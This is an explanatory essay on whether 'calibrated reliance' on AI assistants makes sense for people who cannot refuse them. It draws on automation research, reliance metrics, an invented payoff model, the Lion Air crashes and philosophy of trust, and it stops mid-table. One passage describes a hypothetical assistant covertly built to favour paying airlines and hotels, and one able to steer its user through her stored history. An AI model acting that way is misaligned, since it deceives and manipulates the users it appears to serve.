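# Calibrating reliance on AI assistants when refusing them is costly

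## What calibrated reliance means

Calibrated reliance is the goal of depending on an automated system as much as it deserves for the task at hand, and no more. Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers developed the idea. Companies and regulators now repeat it to users of AI assistants, the conversational programs that answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks. The advice tends to be written for users who can stop using an assistant if they find it unreliable.

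Some users cannot do that, or would be worse off if they did. Three invented cases illustrate this. A worker checks refund claims at a firm that sets a weekly quota for AI use and penalises anyone who misses it. A claimant needs housing benefit from an office that has closed its counter and phone line and answers only through an assistant. A consumer has talked to one assistant for years, and it holds a record of her illnesses, finances and tentative plans. She is free to switch, but a rival product would start with no information about her. Any of the three might come to doubt the assistant, and it is not obvious what they should do then.

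### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person relies on something when she acts as if it will do what she expects, whatever she feels or believes about it. A claimant who fills in a form as an assistant instructs is relying on it, even if she thinks it is useless. Trust is an attitude, and on most philosophical accounts it goes beyond reliance, because a person who trusts expects goodwill or a kept commitment and can be betrayed. Engineers and psychologists often use "trust" to mean only a confident expectation that a system will help. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy for a task if it deserves trust for that task. An assistant may be trustworthy for summarising a letter but not for working out whether an appeal deadline has passed.

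Calibrated trust is trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. The corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people may have to rely on a system they trust little. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, writes that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone, and that people who resist AI may be acting on a principle about agency or dignity, even when an observer sees only irrational aversion. The refund firm's log of who met the quota is therefore poor evidence of how well its staff rely on the assistant.

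### From cockpits to chat windows

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley classified the problems that arise when people work with automation. They defined "use" as an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that could have helped, often after too many false alarms. "Abuse" occurs when designers automate functions, and managers install the automation, without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They observed that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse.

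The word "voluntary" matters because misuse and disuse are errors by someone who can choose whether to use the system. The worker's quota fits better under abuse, at least if her managers set it without considering its effect on her work, and advice to the worker cannot correct a management error.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, turned the sorting into a goal for designers. It def(ines) trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person achieve their goals. The review gives examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

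Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They added two properties that people who quote them on calibration usually leave out. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system and its long-run average. Users' trust needs a good deal of both when an assistant handles many kinds of task and its developer updates it every few months.

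Lee and See also held that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of engaging the system also affect whether people act on their trust. An employer's rule is another such constraint. Lee and See also described a feedback loop in which people who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they see little of how it performs and have few chances to correct their distrust.

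The goal has since spread well beyond the control room. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call trust calibration the dominant framing of AI-assisted decisions and trace its spread into medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment and, most recently, language models. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes corporate policies that warn against over-reliance. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a provision of the European Union's AI Act that does not yet apply and is meant to keep the people who oversee high-risk systems aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output.

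Benk and Sokol think calibration is being applied where its assumptions don't hold. It requires a standard of correctness and stable user goals. In their example, a hiker in fog follows an app that correctly picks the shorter of two paths, but the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The app was trustworthy about distance, but this showed very little about whether following it was wise. An assistant may also change the preferences by which its user judges it. By this argument, calibration suits the refund claims, most of which presumably have a right answer, much better than the consumer's question about whether to change career.

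### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers can measure reliance directly when a right answer exists. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participant decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Without the first decision, an experimenter cannot tell someone who followed the advice from someone who already agreed with it.

Suppose the worker does this for twenty refund claims, each of which the firm should either pay or refuse. The answers below are invented.

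| Worker's first answer | Assistant's advice | Worker's final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| wrong | right | right | 4 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 |

Worker and assistant disagree at first on ten claims, the last four rows. Raees and Papangelis give formulas for three measures, all of which divide by that number:

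- Switch rate: the worker changes her answer to match the assistant's on 4 + 3 = 7 claims, so the rate is 7/10, or 70%.
- Over-reliance: she abandons a right answer for the assistant's wrong one on 3 claims, giving 3/10, or 30%.
- Under-reliance: she ends with a wrong answer despite right advice on 2 claims, giving 2/10, or 20%.

An over-reliance rate depends on its denominator. Many writers, including Raees and Papangelis elsewhere in the same review, define over-reliance more broadly, as accepting wrong advice. The assistant was wrong on six claims and the worker ended up agreeing with it on five, so that definition gives a rate of 83% from the same table. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two measures that split the disagreements by who was right. The worker switched to the assistant's answer in four of the six disagreements where the assistant was right (67%),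 and kept her own answer in only one of the four where she was right (25%).

A deeper problem with the usual definitions is that they can suggest a person relied on an AI both too little and too much. The worker got 12 claims right alone, the assistant got 14, and together they got 13. Because they did worse together than the assistant did alone, it seems she should have relied on it more. Yet she lost more claims by accepting bad advice than by rejecting good advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to the same contradiction in published experiments. They argue that it arises because the standard definition mixes up how often a person follows the AI with how well the person tells good advice from bad.

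Guo and colleagues address this by comparing the real person with two ideal reasoners who see the same information. One is unconstrained, and the other must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. If we assume, generously, that the claim files contain enough to settle every disagreement, the unconstrained reasoner switches to the assistant's answer on the six claims where the assistant is right and scores 18. The constrained reasoner has to switch seven times, so it also gives up one right answer and scores 17. The worker scored 13, five below the unconstrained ideal. She lost one of those five claims by following the assistant too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and four by following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. They express each loss as a share of the most that combining human and AI could gain. In this example, a rule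 that changed only how often the worker followed the assistant could not reduce the larger loss.

These measures have limits that matter for compulsory use. In every approach Raees and Papangelis describe, the human keeps control of the final decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI. The metrics mostly suit tasks where a participant accepts or rejects a single answer, but an assistant's draft letter may be partly right, or right for one reader and useless to another. Raees and Papangelis consider measures for generative AI badly underexplored.

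### Justified trust in an assistant and its developer

A tally of right and wrong answers also doesn't show whose interests the assistant serves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Such an agent can also act against the user's interests. A companion paper, *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024), sets out what would justify trust in such a system.

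Manzini and colleagues distinguish between trusting an assistant and trusting its developer. In either case, users can expect competence, meaning the ability to do what the assistant or developer is supposed to do, and alignment, meaning a fit with the user's values and interests. A trustworthy assistant has to meet both expectations. Its developer must be competent enough to build a capable assistant, and must have the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. Trust is "justified" when the available evidence gives the user good reason to trust, though the user has no duty to. Manzini and colleagues want that evidence to come from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance.

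Trust can fail in any of the four combinations. Marketing may inflate what people think an assistant can do, and people who remember an older version may underrate a new one. A developer may lack the competence to make a product safe for essential daily tasks. A medical assistant that learned from a forum of non-experts may give convincing but unsafe advice, even though its developer meant well. Misalignment on the developer's side is the hardest for a user to detect. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of the assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to her taste, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. Every flight it books might be good, so checking its answers for errors would not reveal the bias. The consumer with years of stored history is especially exposed, because the assistant could use the same record to steer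 her that it uses to help her.

Distrust can also be harmful. Manzini and colleagues warn that assistants may come to control access to services that people's material well-being depends on, such as healthcare or government benefits. Distrust that leads people to refuse the technology could then widen inequality, especially if, as Manzini and colleagues expect, it is concentrated among groups such as older people and communities that earlier technologies have disadvantaged.

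They have in mind distrust of assistants that are in fact aligned with their users, and the remedy for that mistake is better evidence. That remedy doesn't help the claimant if her benefits assistant really is unreliable. Her distrust is then well calibrated, but she still loses her housing benefit if she refuses to use the assistant, just as she would if her distrust were mistaken.

### Three choices inside one word

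"Relying on an assistant" can refer to three choices: whether to use any assistant for some purpose, which assistant to use, and how far to act on a given output. Benk and Sokol make a related distinction between a choice and the decision about how to make it, in which consulting an AI is one of several strategies. Appropriate reliance, as experimenters measure it, concerns only how far to act on an output. Refusal here means choosing not to use any assistant for some purpose.

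The three people have different amounts of control over these choices. The worker has to use an assistant to meet her quota, and her firm has probably picked the product. She can still overrule it claim by claim, or even run every claim through it and ignore the results, a practice known as nominal use. But if the quota counts accepted recommendations, it limits that choice too. The claimant can refuse only by giving up her benefit, and the office offers no rival assistant. She may compare the assistant's instructions with the published rules if she has the time and skill, but when it tells her that her application has lapsed, she has hardly any advice to accept or reject. The consumer has all three choices in principle, but the burden of switching keeps her with her current assistant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that people with abundant resources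 and support can treat an assistant's guidance as one input among many and compare it with advice from family and professionals.

The problem is whether "rely on it as much as it deserves" is still usable advice for people who cannot choose whether to use an assistant, or which one, without serious loss. There are four main views. The first is that people can still calibrate their reliance when they are compelled to use an assistant, because they can judge how far to act on each output. The second is that trust may require the freedom to refuse, so people required to use an assistant can rely on it without being in a position to trust it. The third would shift the burden from users to institutions and aim for assured reliance, which rests on outside guarantees such as law, certification and liability. The fourth would protect refusal by keeping a workable way to do without an assistant. *Statistical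 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes regulators as seeming to offer people either an opt-out or strong safeguards, though a legislature could provide both.

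## Why calibration may survive compulsory use

An employer can order a worker to use an assistant, but the order gives her no evidence about whether the assistant is accurate. How far she should believe it about refund claims still depends on how often it is right about them. She usually still decides which of its outputs to act on, so there is a case for keeping the advice about calibration.

People can easily use an assistant without relying on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people small tasks, such as adding two numbers, with a chatbot below the answer box. They counted anyone who typed a single prompt as having used AI. Some of these users only wanted to double-check their own answer, and others typed a prompt out of curiosity and did nothing with the reply. Yu and colleagues accept that their count is a rough proxy that doesn't capture how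 people used the chatbot. The refund firm's log has the same limitation, because it also records workers who open the assistant only to avoid the penalty. Irlenbusch draws a similar conclusion about personal data. In one experiment he surveys, people shared more of it when they had a strategic incentive and could compare themselves with their peers, so their sharing may have reflected competitive pressure rather than confidence in whoever collected the data.

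Compulsory use may even make calibration more valuable. A worker who must use an assistant every day will keep running into its errors, whereas someone free to stop using it can avoid them by quitting. The worker therefore has more to gain from knowing when the assistant fails.

### Systems that people did not choose

People have long depended on machines that someone else chose, though some people can do more than others when a machine fails. A passenger can choose an airline, but once she is on board, her opinion of the autopilot doesn't affect the flight. A patient in an emergency ward doesn't choose the infusion pump, but she can tell a nurse that it seems to be running too fast. A pilot has to fly the aircraft the airline bought, but can switch off some of its functions.

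Two crews faced this situation in October 2018, when they flew the same Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX on consecutive flights with the same fault. A sensor was giving false readings, and an automated system called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS.

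The crew flying from Bali to Jakarta landed safely. Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that these pilots eventually noticed the stabiliser, the tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down, moving without a command. They stopped it with the cutout switches and flew on, adjusting it by hand with a wheel, according to the findings quoted by the aviation site AirInsight. Fortune (2018) reported that the next crew kept the plane under control for about ten minutes before it crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

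Neither crew could leave the aircraft. The Bali crew survived by ceasing to rely on one function while still relying on the rest of the plane, which is what Lee and See meant by specificity. To do this, they needed to see what the stabiliser was doing and have a switch that stopped it, but they didn't need to know what MCAS was.

The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the pilots also had help from a third Lion Air pilot, who was riding in the cockpit. The investigators thought it was wrong to assume that crews would fall back on their training, because nothing in the cockpit immediately connected the movement with the procedure for it. The case supports the idea that a captive user gains a great deal from recognising a failure, but these users were trained professionals with a cutout switch. The housing claimant has no training and no way to switch the system off, so her position is closer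 to that of the passengers.

### A model of the choice

A small model can separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of having few options. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. A right result is worth 100 points to the user and a wrong one costs her 200. The assistant is right with probability 0.6, and she is right with probability 0.8 when she works alone. She knows both figures, so her belief about the assistant is accurate throughout. She has four options:

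- **Accept** the assistant's output. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.
- **Check** the output. She catches 80% of the assistant's errors and corrects them, so the result is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. That is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 200 = 76, minus the verification cost, *k*.
- **Use it nominally.** She runs the task through the assistant but does the work herself. Her own work is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, and the extra step costs 5, which leaves 35.
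- **Refuse.** She does the work herself for 40, minus the exclusion cost, *E*.

| Situation | *k* | *E* | Accept | Check | Nominal use | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | 60 | 0 | −20 | 16 | 35 | 40 | Refuse |
| Mandate | 60 | 70 | −20 | 16 | 35 | −30 | Nominal use |
| Only channel | 60 | 70 | −20 | 16 | not available | −30 | Check |
| Only channel, costly checks | 100 | 70 | −20 | −24 | not available | −30 | Accept |

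A user who is free to refuse should refuse, because the assistant is worse at the task than she is. Once the mandate raises the exclusion cost to 70, she should use the assistant only nominally and do the work herself. The last two rows fit the claimant better, because her office accepts only applications that the assistant has prepared, so she can't do the work herself. She should check the output if checking costs 60, but accept it unchecked if checking costs 100, perhaps because the rules are long and she would have to pay an adviser.

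*E* appears only in the payoff for refusing. Raising it from 0 to 70, or to 7,000, doesn't change the order of the other options, so nominal use still ranks above checking, and checking above accepting. A penalty for refusal therefore gives the worker no reason to believe the assistant more, or to act on its output more often, than if she had chosen to use it. This is the best support in the model for the view that calibration survives compulsory use.

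The claimant who faces costly checks is a problem for the view. She knows the assistant is wrong 40% of the time, and she accepts its output anyway. Someone who wrongly thought it was right 95% of the time would do the same, so her accurate belief no longer guides what she does with the output.

Calibration still matters at some levels of accuracy, though. With the same costs, she should pay to check if the assistant were right only 55% of the time, and refuse if it were right less than half the time. Her choice would be the same at every level of accuracy only if checking and refusing each cost at least 240 points.

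### How much the accurate belief is worth

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best plan that can use it, minus that of the best plan that can't. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that this value is never negative, because a person can always ignore what she learns, and that it is zero if the same action is best whatever she learns.

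Suppose a new user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 60% of the time. If she is free to refuse and can't learn which, she should refuse and get 40. If she can learn which, she accepts a good assistant's output for 85 and refuses a poor one's for 40, which averages 62.5. Knowing is therefore worth 22.5 points per task. It is worth 25 under the mandate, 18 when the assistant is the only channel, and nothing when checks are burdensome too. So the idea that captive users have more reason to know when a tool fails is right by a small margin for the worker under a mandate, but wrong for the claimant, whose knowledge loses value as her alternatives disappear.

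These figures treat the assistant as equally unreliable on every task, which is unfair to the calibration view. Suppose instead that it is right on 90% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, that the two kinds are equally common, and that the user can tell them apart at a glance. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. With costly checks and no other channel, she can accept the routine outputs, which are worth 70 each, and check the unusual ones, which are worth −42 each after checking. Her average rises from −20 to 14 because she knows where the errors fall, and knowing only the overall accuracy would not have helped her.

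This also holds when a firm dictates how often its staff must follow the assistant, as Guo and colleagues illustrate with their constrained reasoner. Besides delegation, Benk and Sokol list rules that people adopt before the cases arrive. Even if a mandate forces the worker to run every claim through the assistant, she could still make it a rule to work out every unusual claim by hand.

She can do that only if her employer lets her disagree with the tool. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, a 2026 training framework, includes the measure that an AI system doesn't penalise users for rejecting, ignoring or questioning its suggestions. It also calls for organisations to define when people should question or verify an output. A quota on use could meet both conditions, but a quota on accepted recommendations would break the first.

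### Calibrated belief and calibrated action

The user in the model has a calibrated belief because she knows how often the assistant is right. Calibrated action means choosing the best option given that belief and the downsides of each option. Her belief is the same in all four situations, but she acts differently in each. An observer who saw only her behaviour could easily conclude that she distrusted the assistant in the first situation and trusted it in the last. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, cites earlier findings that people's reported trust can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour, depending on how they interact with a system and how the risk is framed.

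The usual standards for judging reliance leave out the cost of the alternatives. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two such standards. Under the familiar one, outcome-graded reliance, whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether each recommendation turns out to be correct. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person defers to the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would.

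The second standard is fairer, since nobody can know in advance which outputs will be wrong. But the claimant who faces burdensome checks fails both. She over-relies by outcome on the 40% of occasions when the assistant errs, and by strategy every time, because she would be right more often if she could do the work herself. She has still picked the best option open to her. Calling this over-reliance blames her judgement for a problem caused by the burdens somebody else has imposed.

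Guo and colleagues separate forming a correct belief about the AI from acting well on that belief, and suggest a different remedy for each kind of failure. People who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need to see its test results. People who know its accuracy but don't act on it may need better incentives, or an interface that makes them think before they answer. Neither remedy would help the claimant, who isn't making either mistake. She would start checking if it cost less than 96 points.

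Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, get a similar result from a more general model. Their worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the output, redoing the task if she finds an error. She chooses what is best for herself, but her employer typically loses more from a wrong result than she does. In the basic version, she knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Even without any bias or false belief, workers who are bad at spotting errors may delegate without checking, and their work can end up worse for the employer than before they had the AI. A slight difference in checking skill can be enough to switch a worker from one way of working to another.

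Huang and colleagues then limited the time or attention workers could spend. Some who would otherwise have done the task by hand delegated it without checking. This seriously complicates the claim that a penalty doesn't change the ranking. The refund firm that sets the quota probably also sets the number of claims per day. If it raises that number because staff now have an assistant, it makes checking and working by hand harder, as well as refusing.

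Accurate beliefs also matter in the same model. When workers thought an AI that was right 65% of the time was right 70% of the time, harmful delegation became more common. When they thought it was right 60% of the time, more of them worked by hand, which avoided some of the harm but also lost some of the gains. These errors of five percentage points mattered for workers who were close to switching between delegating and working by hand.

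The 80% catch rate in the refund example may be too high. Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a reading as right only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not a test of it, and one clinician is weak evidence. But if the user in the refund example caught errors at that rate, she should check only if the burden of checking is less than about 11 points. She would then knowingly accept poor output much more often than the table suggests.

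People also need accurate beliefs about how much effort an assistant saves, because delegating a task makes sense when it takes less effort than doing the task oneself. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, with 2,691 participants across three studies, people expected the chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks it made them about ten seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt and reading the reply took longer than doing the task. People who had just used the chatbot were more inclined to think it saved time, so experience didn't correct the mistake. All the tasks took less than five minutes and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so the figures don't apply to long tasks that current systems can finish alone. They do suggest that a worker could judge the assistant's accuracy perfectly and still stop doing short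 claims herself because she wrongly believes that delegating them saves time.

### When the user has to accept the output

A person who has to use an output usually still has decisions to make afterwards, and the textbook definition of the value of information includes those later decisions. The claimant may have to submit whatever the assistant produces, but she can decide how to prepare in case it is wrong.

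Suppose that for 20 points she can halve the damage from a wrong result, from 200 to 100. She might apply a month early, keep copies of everything, or set aside some rent money. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, these precautions raise her expected payoff from −20 to 0. If it is right 95% of the time, they lower her expected payoff from 85 to 70. Her belief about the assistant therefore again affects what she does, even though she still accepts every output.

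An accurate belief also helps her to complain. If she expects frequent errors, she will read a rejection letter as a possible mistake and look up the deadline for an appeal, whereas a more trusting claimant might assume that she didn't qualify. This helps only if she can appeal and has the time to do so. Precautions and appeals also do much less than the original advice, which seemed to offer a way to avoid acting on bad output at all.

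Warning other people can matter more than anything the user does for herself, as the Lion Air flights show. After the Bali crew landed in Jakarta, their captain gave an incomplete report that left out the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The omission kept maintenance crews from investigating, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and the plane took off again with the fault still in it.

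## Why trust may require the freedom to refuse

The claimant in the payoff model knows how often the assistant is wrong, and she picks the best option open to her. Someone could accept this and still object to calling her reliance calibrated trust. Her office has closed every other channel, so she submits to the assistant because she has to. On this view, telling her to trust it as much as it deserves misdescribes her situation.

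The objection draws on two ideas from philosophy: that trust is a willing kind of dependence, and that people don't act willingly when they have no acceptable alternative. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A person who trusts someone willingly puts something she cares about in their power, or willingly leaves it there.
2. A person with no acceptable alternative doesn't do this willingly.
3. The claimant has no acceptable alternative to using the assistant.
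4. She therefore doesn't trust it, and it makes no sense to ask her to trust it to the right degree.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) hints at the same idea. It treats trust as an attempt to anticipate what a system will do when something is at stake. In its credit-scoring example, loan applicants trust the model if they believe it will work in their interest and (a condition given in brackets) they have a choice about using it. The reason for this condition isn't obvious, since an applicant with no choice runs the same risk of being unfairly refused a loan and has just as much reason to anticipate what the model will do.

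The second step is the doubtful one, and whether it holds depends on what trust is.

### What trust adds to reliance

As a first approximation, Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". A person who trusts someone gives them the chance to harm something she cares about, confident that they won't. If they do, they have betrayed her. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, merely relied on him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down.

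Baier's examples suggest that "accepted" need not mean the person could have said no. She imagined shoppers who go on buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, because they have no choice. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. Presumably the shoppers had no other shop before the poisoning either, and they trusted it then. They stopped trusting it when they lost their confidence that nobody meant them harm. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier linked trust to a willingness "to be or remain within their power", and a person can be willing to remain within someone's power even if she couldn't have left.

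One passage in the 1986 essay fits the objection better. Baier considered people in a systematically unjust or coercive network, whose interests conflict with those of the people in power. They usually have to leave what they value exposed, so they act as if they trusted while feeling "proper distrust". This describes a claimant who doubts her benefits office well. But these people distrust the powerful because their interests conflict, and their lack of choice explains only why they don't act on that distrust.

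Richard Holton (1994) gave choice a larger role. His central case is the trust fall, in which people let themselves fall into the arms of others. According to C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2023), Holton thinks that people can decide to trust before they know whether anyone will catch them. Holton also held that trusting someone means treating them as responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed by them. He claimed only that trust can begin with a decision, not that it must, so his view leaves room for trust by people who couldn't decide otherwise. A prisoner who had no say in choosing her guards can still hold them responsible and feel betrayed by them.

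Baier doubted that people can trust at will, except in special cases such as accepting a promise. In her view, "Trust me!" reassures those who already trust but gives others no reason to start. Nguyen regards the trust fall as a marginal case because it is an exercise for people who don't yet trust each other. If they are right, an employer who orders staff to use an assistant can't also order them to trust it, and giving them permission to refuse wouldn't create trust either.

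Karen Jones (1996) describes trust as a feeling of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, which a person can have whether or not she can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones's warning that trust produces "selective interpretation", which means that a trusting person can be fooled. This kind of trust is hard to calibrate even for users who are free to refuse, because optimism leads them to discount some of the evidence they are supposed to respond to. Jones later put more weight on responsiveness. On this view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. By that standard, the benefits office acquired an extra reason to get the claimant's case right when it closed the counter and left her with no alternative.

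Katherine Hawley defined trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, a person trusts someone with a task if she thinks they are committed to it and relies on them to follow through. She distrusts them if she thinks they are committed to it but doesn't rely on them.

Compulsion is a problem for these definitions. Suppose the claimant believes that the office is committed to assessing her fairly, expects it to fail, and follows its assistant's instructions anyway because she must. If following the instructions counts as relying on the office, then she trusts it, and she can't distrust it while she keeps using it. Both results seem wrong. Kelsall, who also defends a commitment account, removes actual reliance from the definition. For Kelsall, roughly, trusting someone means believing that they would keep a commitment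 if one relied on them to keep it. The doubtful claimant doesn't believe this, so she doesn't trust the office, whatever it makes her do. A more confident claimant in the same position might believe it, and she would then trust the office even though she couldn't avoid using it.

Nguyen describes another form of trust, which people can have in objects as well as other people. Trusting something in this sense means being disposed not to question whether it will do its job, and to brush aside doubts about it. He quotes a trail-running manual's advice not to trust wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them. Runners often have nowhere else to step, so following the advice means suspending their trust "even while they are forced to rely". After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and his opinion of the average driver hadn't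 changed, but he could no longer put his worries out of his mind. Similarly, most people trust the ground until an earthquake and stop trusting it afterwards, though they rely on it throughout.

So none of these philosophers says that trust requires the freedom to refuse. They do support the weaker claim that a person can be compelled to use something every day without trusting it at all.

### Whether anyone can trust an AI assistant

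Some philosophers would reject talk of trusting an AI assistant, even for people who are free to refuse it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out their argument before replying to it. They hold that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it, and that AI systems have none of these. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". These critics think the concept of trustworthiness doesn't apply to AI systems at all, so they aren't calling the systems untrustworthy either.

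Hatherley, in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), applies the argument to medicine, where a clinician can have goodwill towards a patient but an AI system can't. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reach the same conclusion about voice assistants and also ask why people still talk about trusting them. A voice assistant does so many things through one simple interface that users would struggle to name what they rely on it for. Its makers design it to seem sociable, and it usually gives answers without any sign of doubt. These features also make calibration hard, because a user who forms one attitude to the whole assistant, rather than to each of its functions, lacks what Lee and See called specificity.

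Manzini and colleagues review three of the replies that defenders of trust in AI have given. People may trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or tested it. They may also know that a machine has no motives and still experience the relationship as one of trust. The third reply is that AI systems behave less predictably than the word "reliance" suggests, and uncertainty is part of what makes trust necessary.

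The appeal to uncertainty proves little, since farmers depend on unpredictable weather without trusting it in a way that could be betrayed. People's experience also cannot settle whether the feeling is appropriate towards an assistant, although it does show that a company could exploit that feeling. Derived trust is more useful. A benefits office has duties to the claimant and can neglect them, so she can trust or distrust the office even if the assistant is only a tool. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) makes the related point that people's relationship to AI partly resembles their relationships with other people and partly those with organisations.

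Nguyen denies that trusting an object always means trusting its maker. A climber with an old rope needs to know whether it will still hold after all its use, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't settle that. In an essay for the New Statesman (2021), he described an online shopping list he shares with his wife. He buys what is on it without asking who added each item, much as he would act on his own memory. He called such trust enormously efficient, and dangerous for the same reason. *Caveat Usor*, a paper that accepts Nguyen's kind of trust in AI, recommends combining it with vigilance, meaning a readiness to start asking questions when signs of failure appear rather than a constant search for them.

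After years of acting on what her assistant tells her, the consumer probably trusts it in Nguyen's sense. She is also freer than the other two to stop using it.

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" and use it for the ethically important choices in how people design and use AI systems. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. They are unconvinced by accounts that reduce trust to a well-founded expectation of good performance, because such accounts make it hard to distinguish trust from reliance.

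If nobody can trust an AI system, then a user who is free to refuse her assistant doesn't trust it any more than the claimant does, and compulsion makes no difference. The objection about refusal then has to be about the claimant's trust in her office, or the worker's trust in her firm.

### When a choice is voluntary

Serena Olsaretti, who has developed the idea of an acceptable alternative in most detail, argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, so a man isn't forced to work overtime merely because he thinks life without a yacht would be unbearable. The person's reason for choosing also matters. If a worker likes an AI assistant and would use it even without a quota, she uses it voluntarily, even if she would lose her job and be left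 destitute if she refused.

Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a libertarian critique, quotes Olsaretti's comparison between a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who accepts any wage because the alternative is severe hardship. She holds that neither acts voluntarily, and for the same reason. The critique objects that, on this view, a worker can count as forced even when nobody forced them.

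Robert Nozick gave the classic version of the rival view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that when other people's actions limit someone's options, whether that person chooses voluntarily depends on whether the others had a right to act as they did. Nozick imagined a group of men and women who all want to marry and agree on who is most desirable. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought this last couple still marry voluntarily, since everyone else was entitled to choose as they did.

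Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, objected that this builds a moral judgement into the definition of "voluntary", and that libertarian defences of the free market depend on it. This risks circularity, because if "voluntary" already means that nobody violated anyone's rights, then calling an exchange voluntary gives no independent reason to think it just. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, also concludes that a purely rights-based idea of voluntariness can't provide such a reason on its own.

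The two definitions give different answers about the worker and the claimant:

| Situation | Olsaretti | Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's contract allows the quota, and similar jobs are easy to find | Voluntary | Voluntary |
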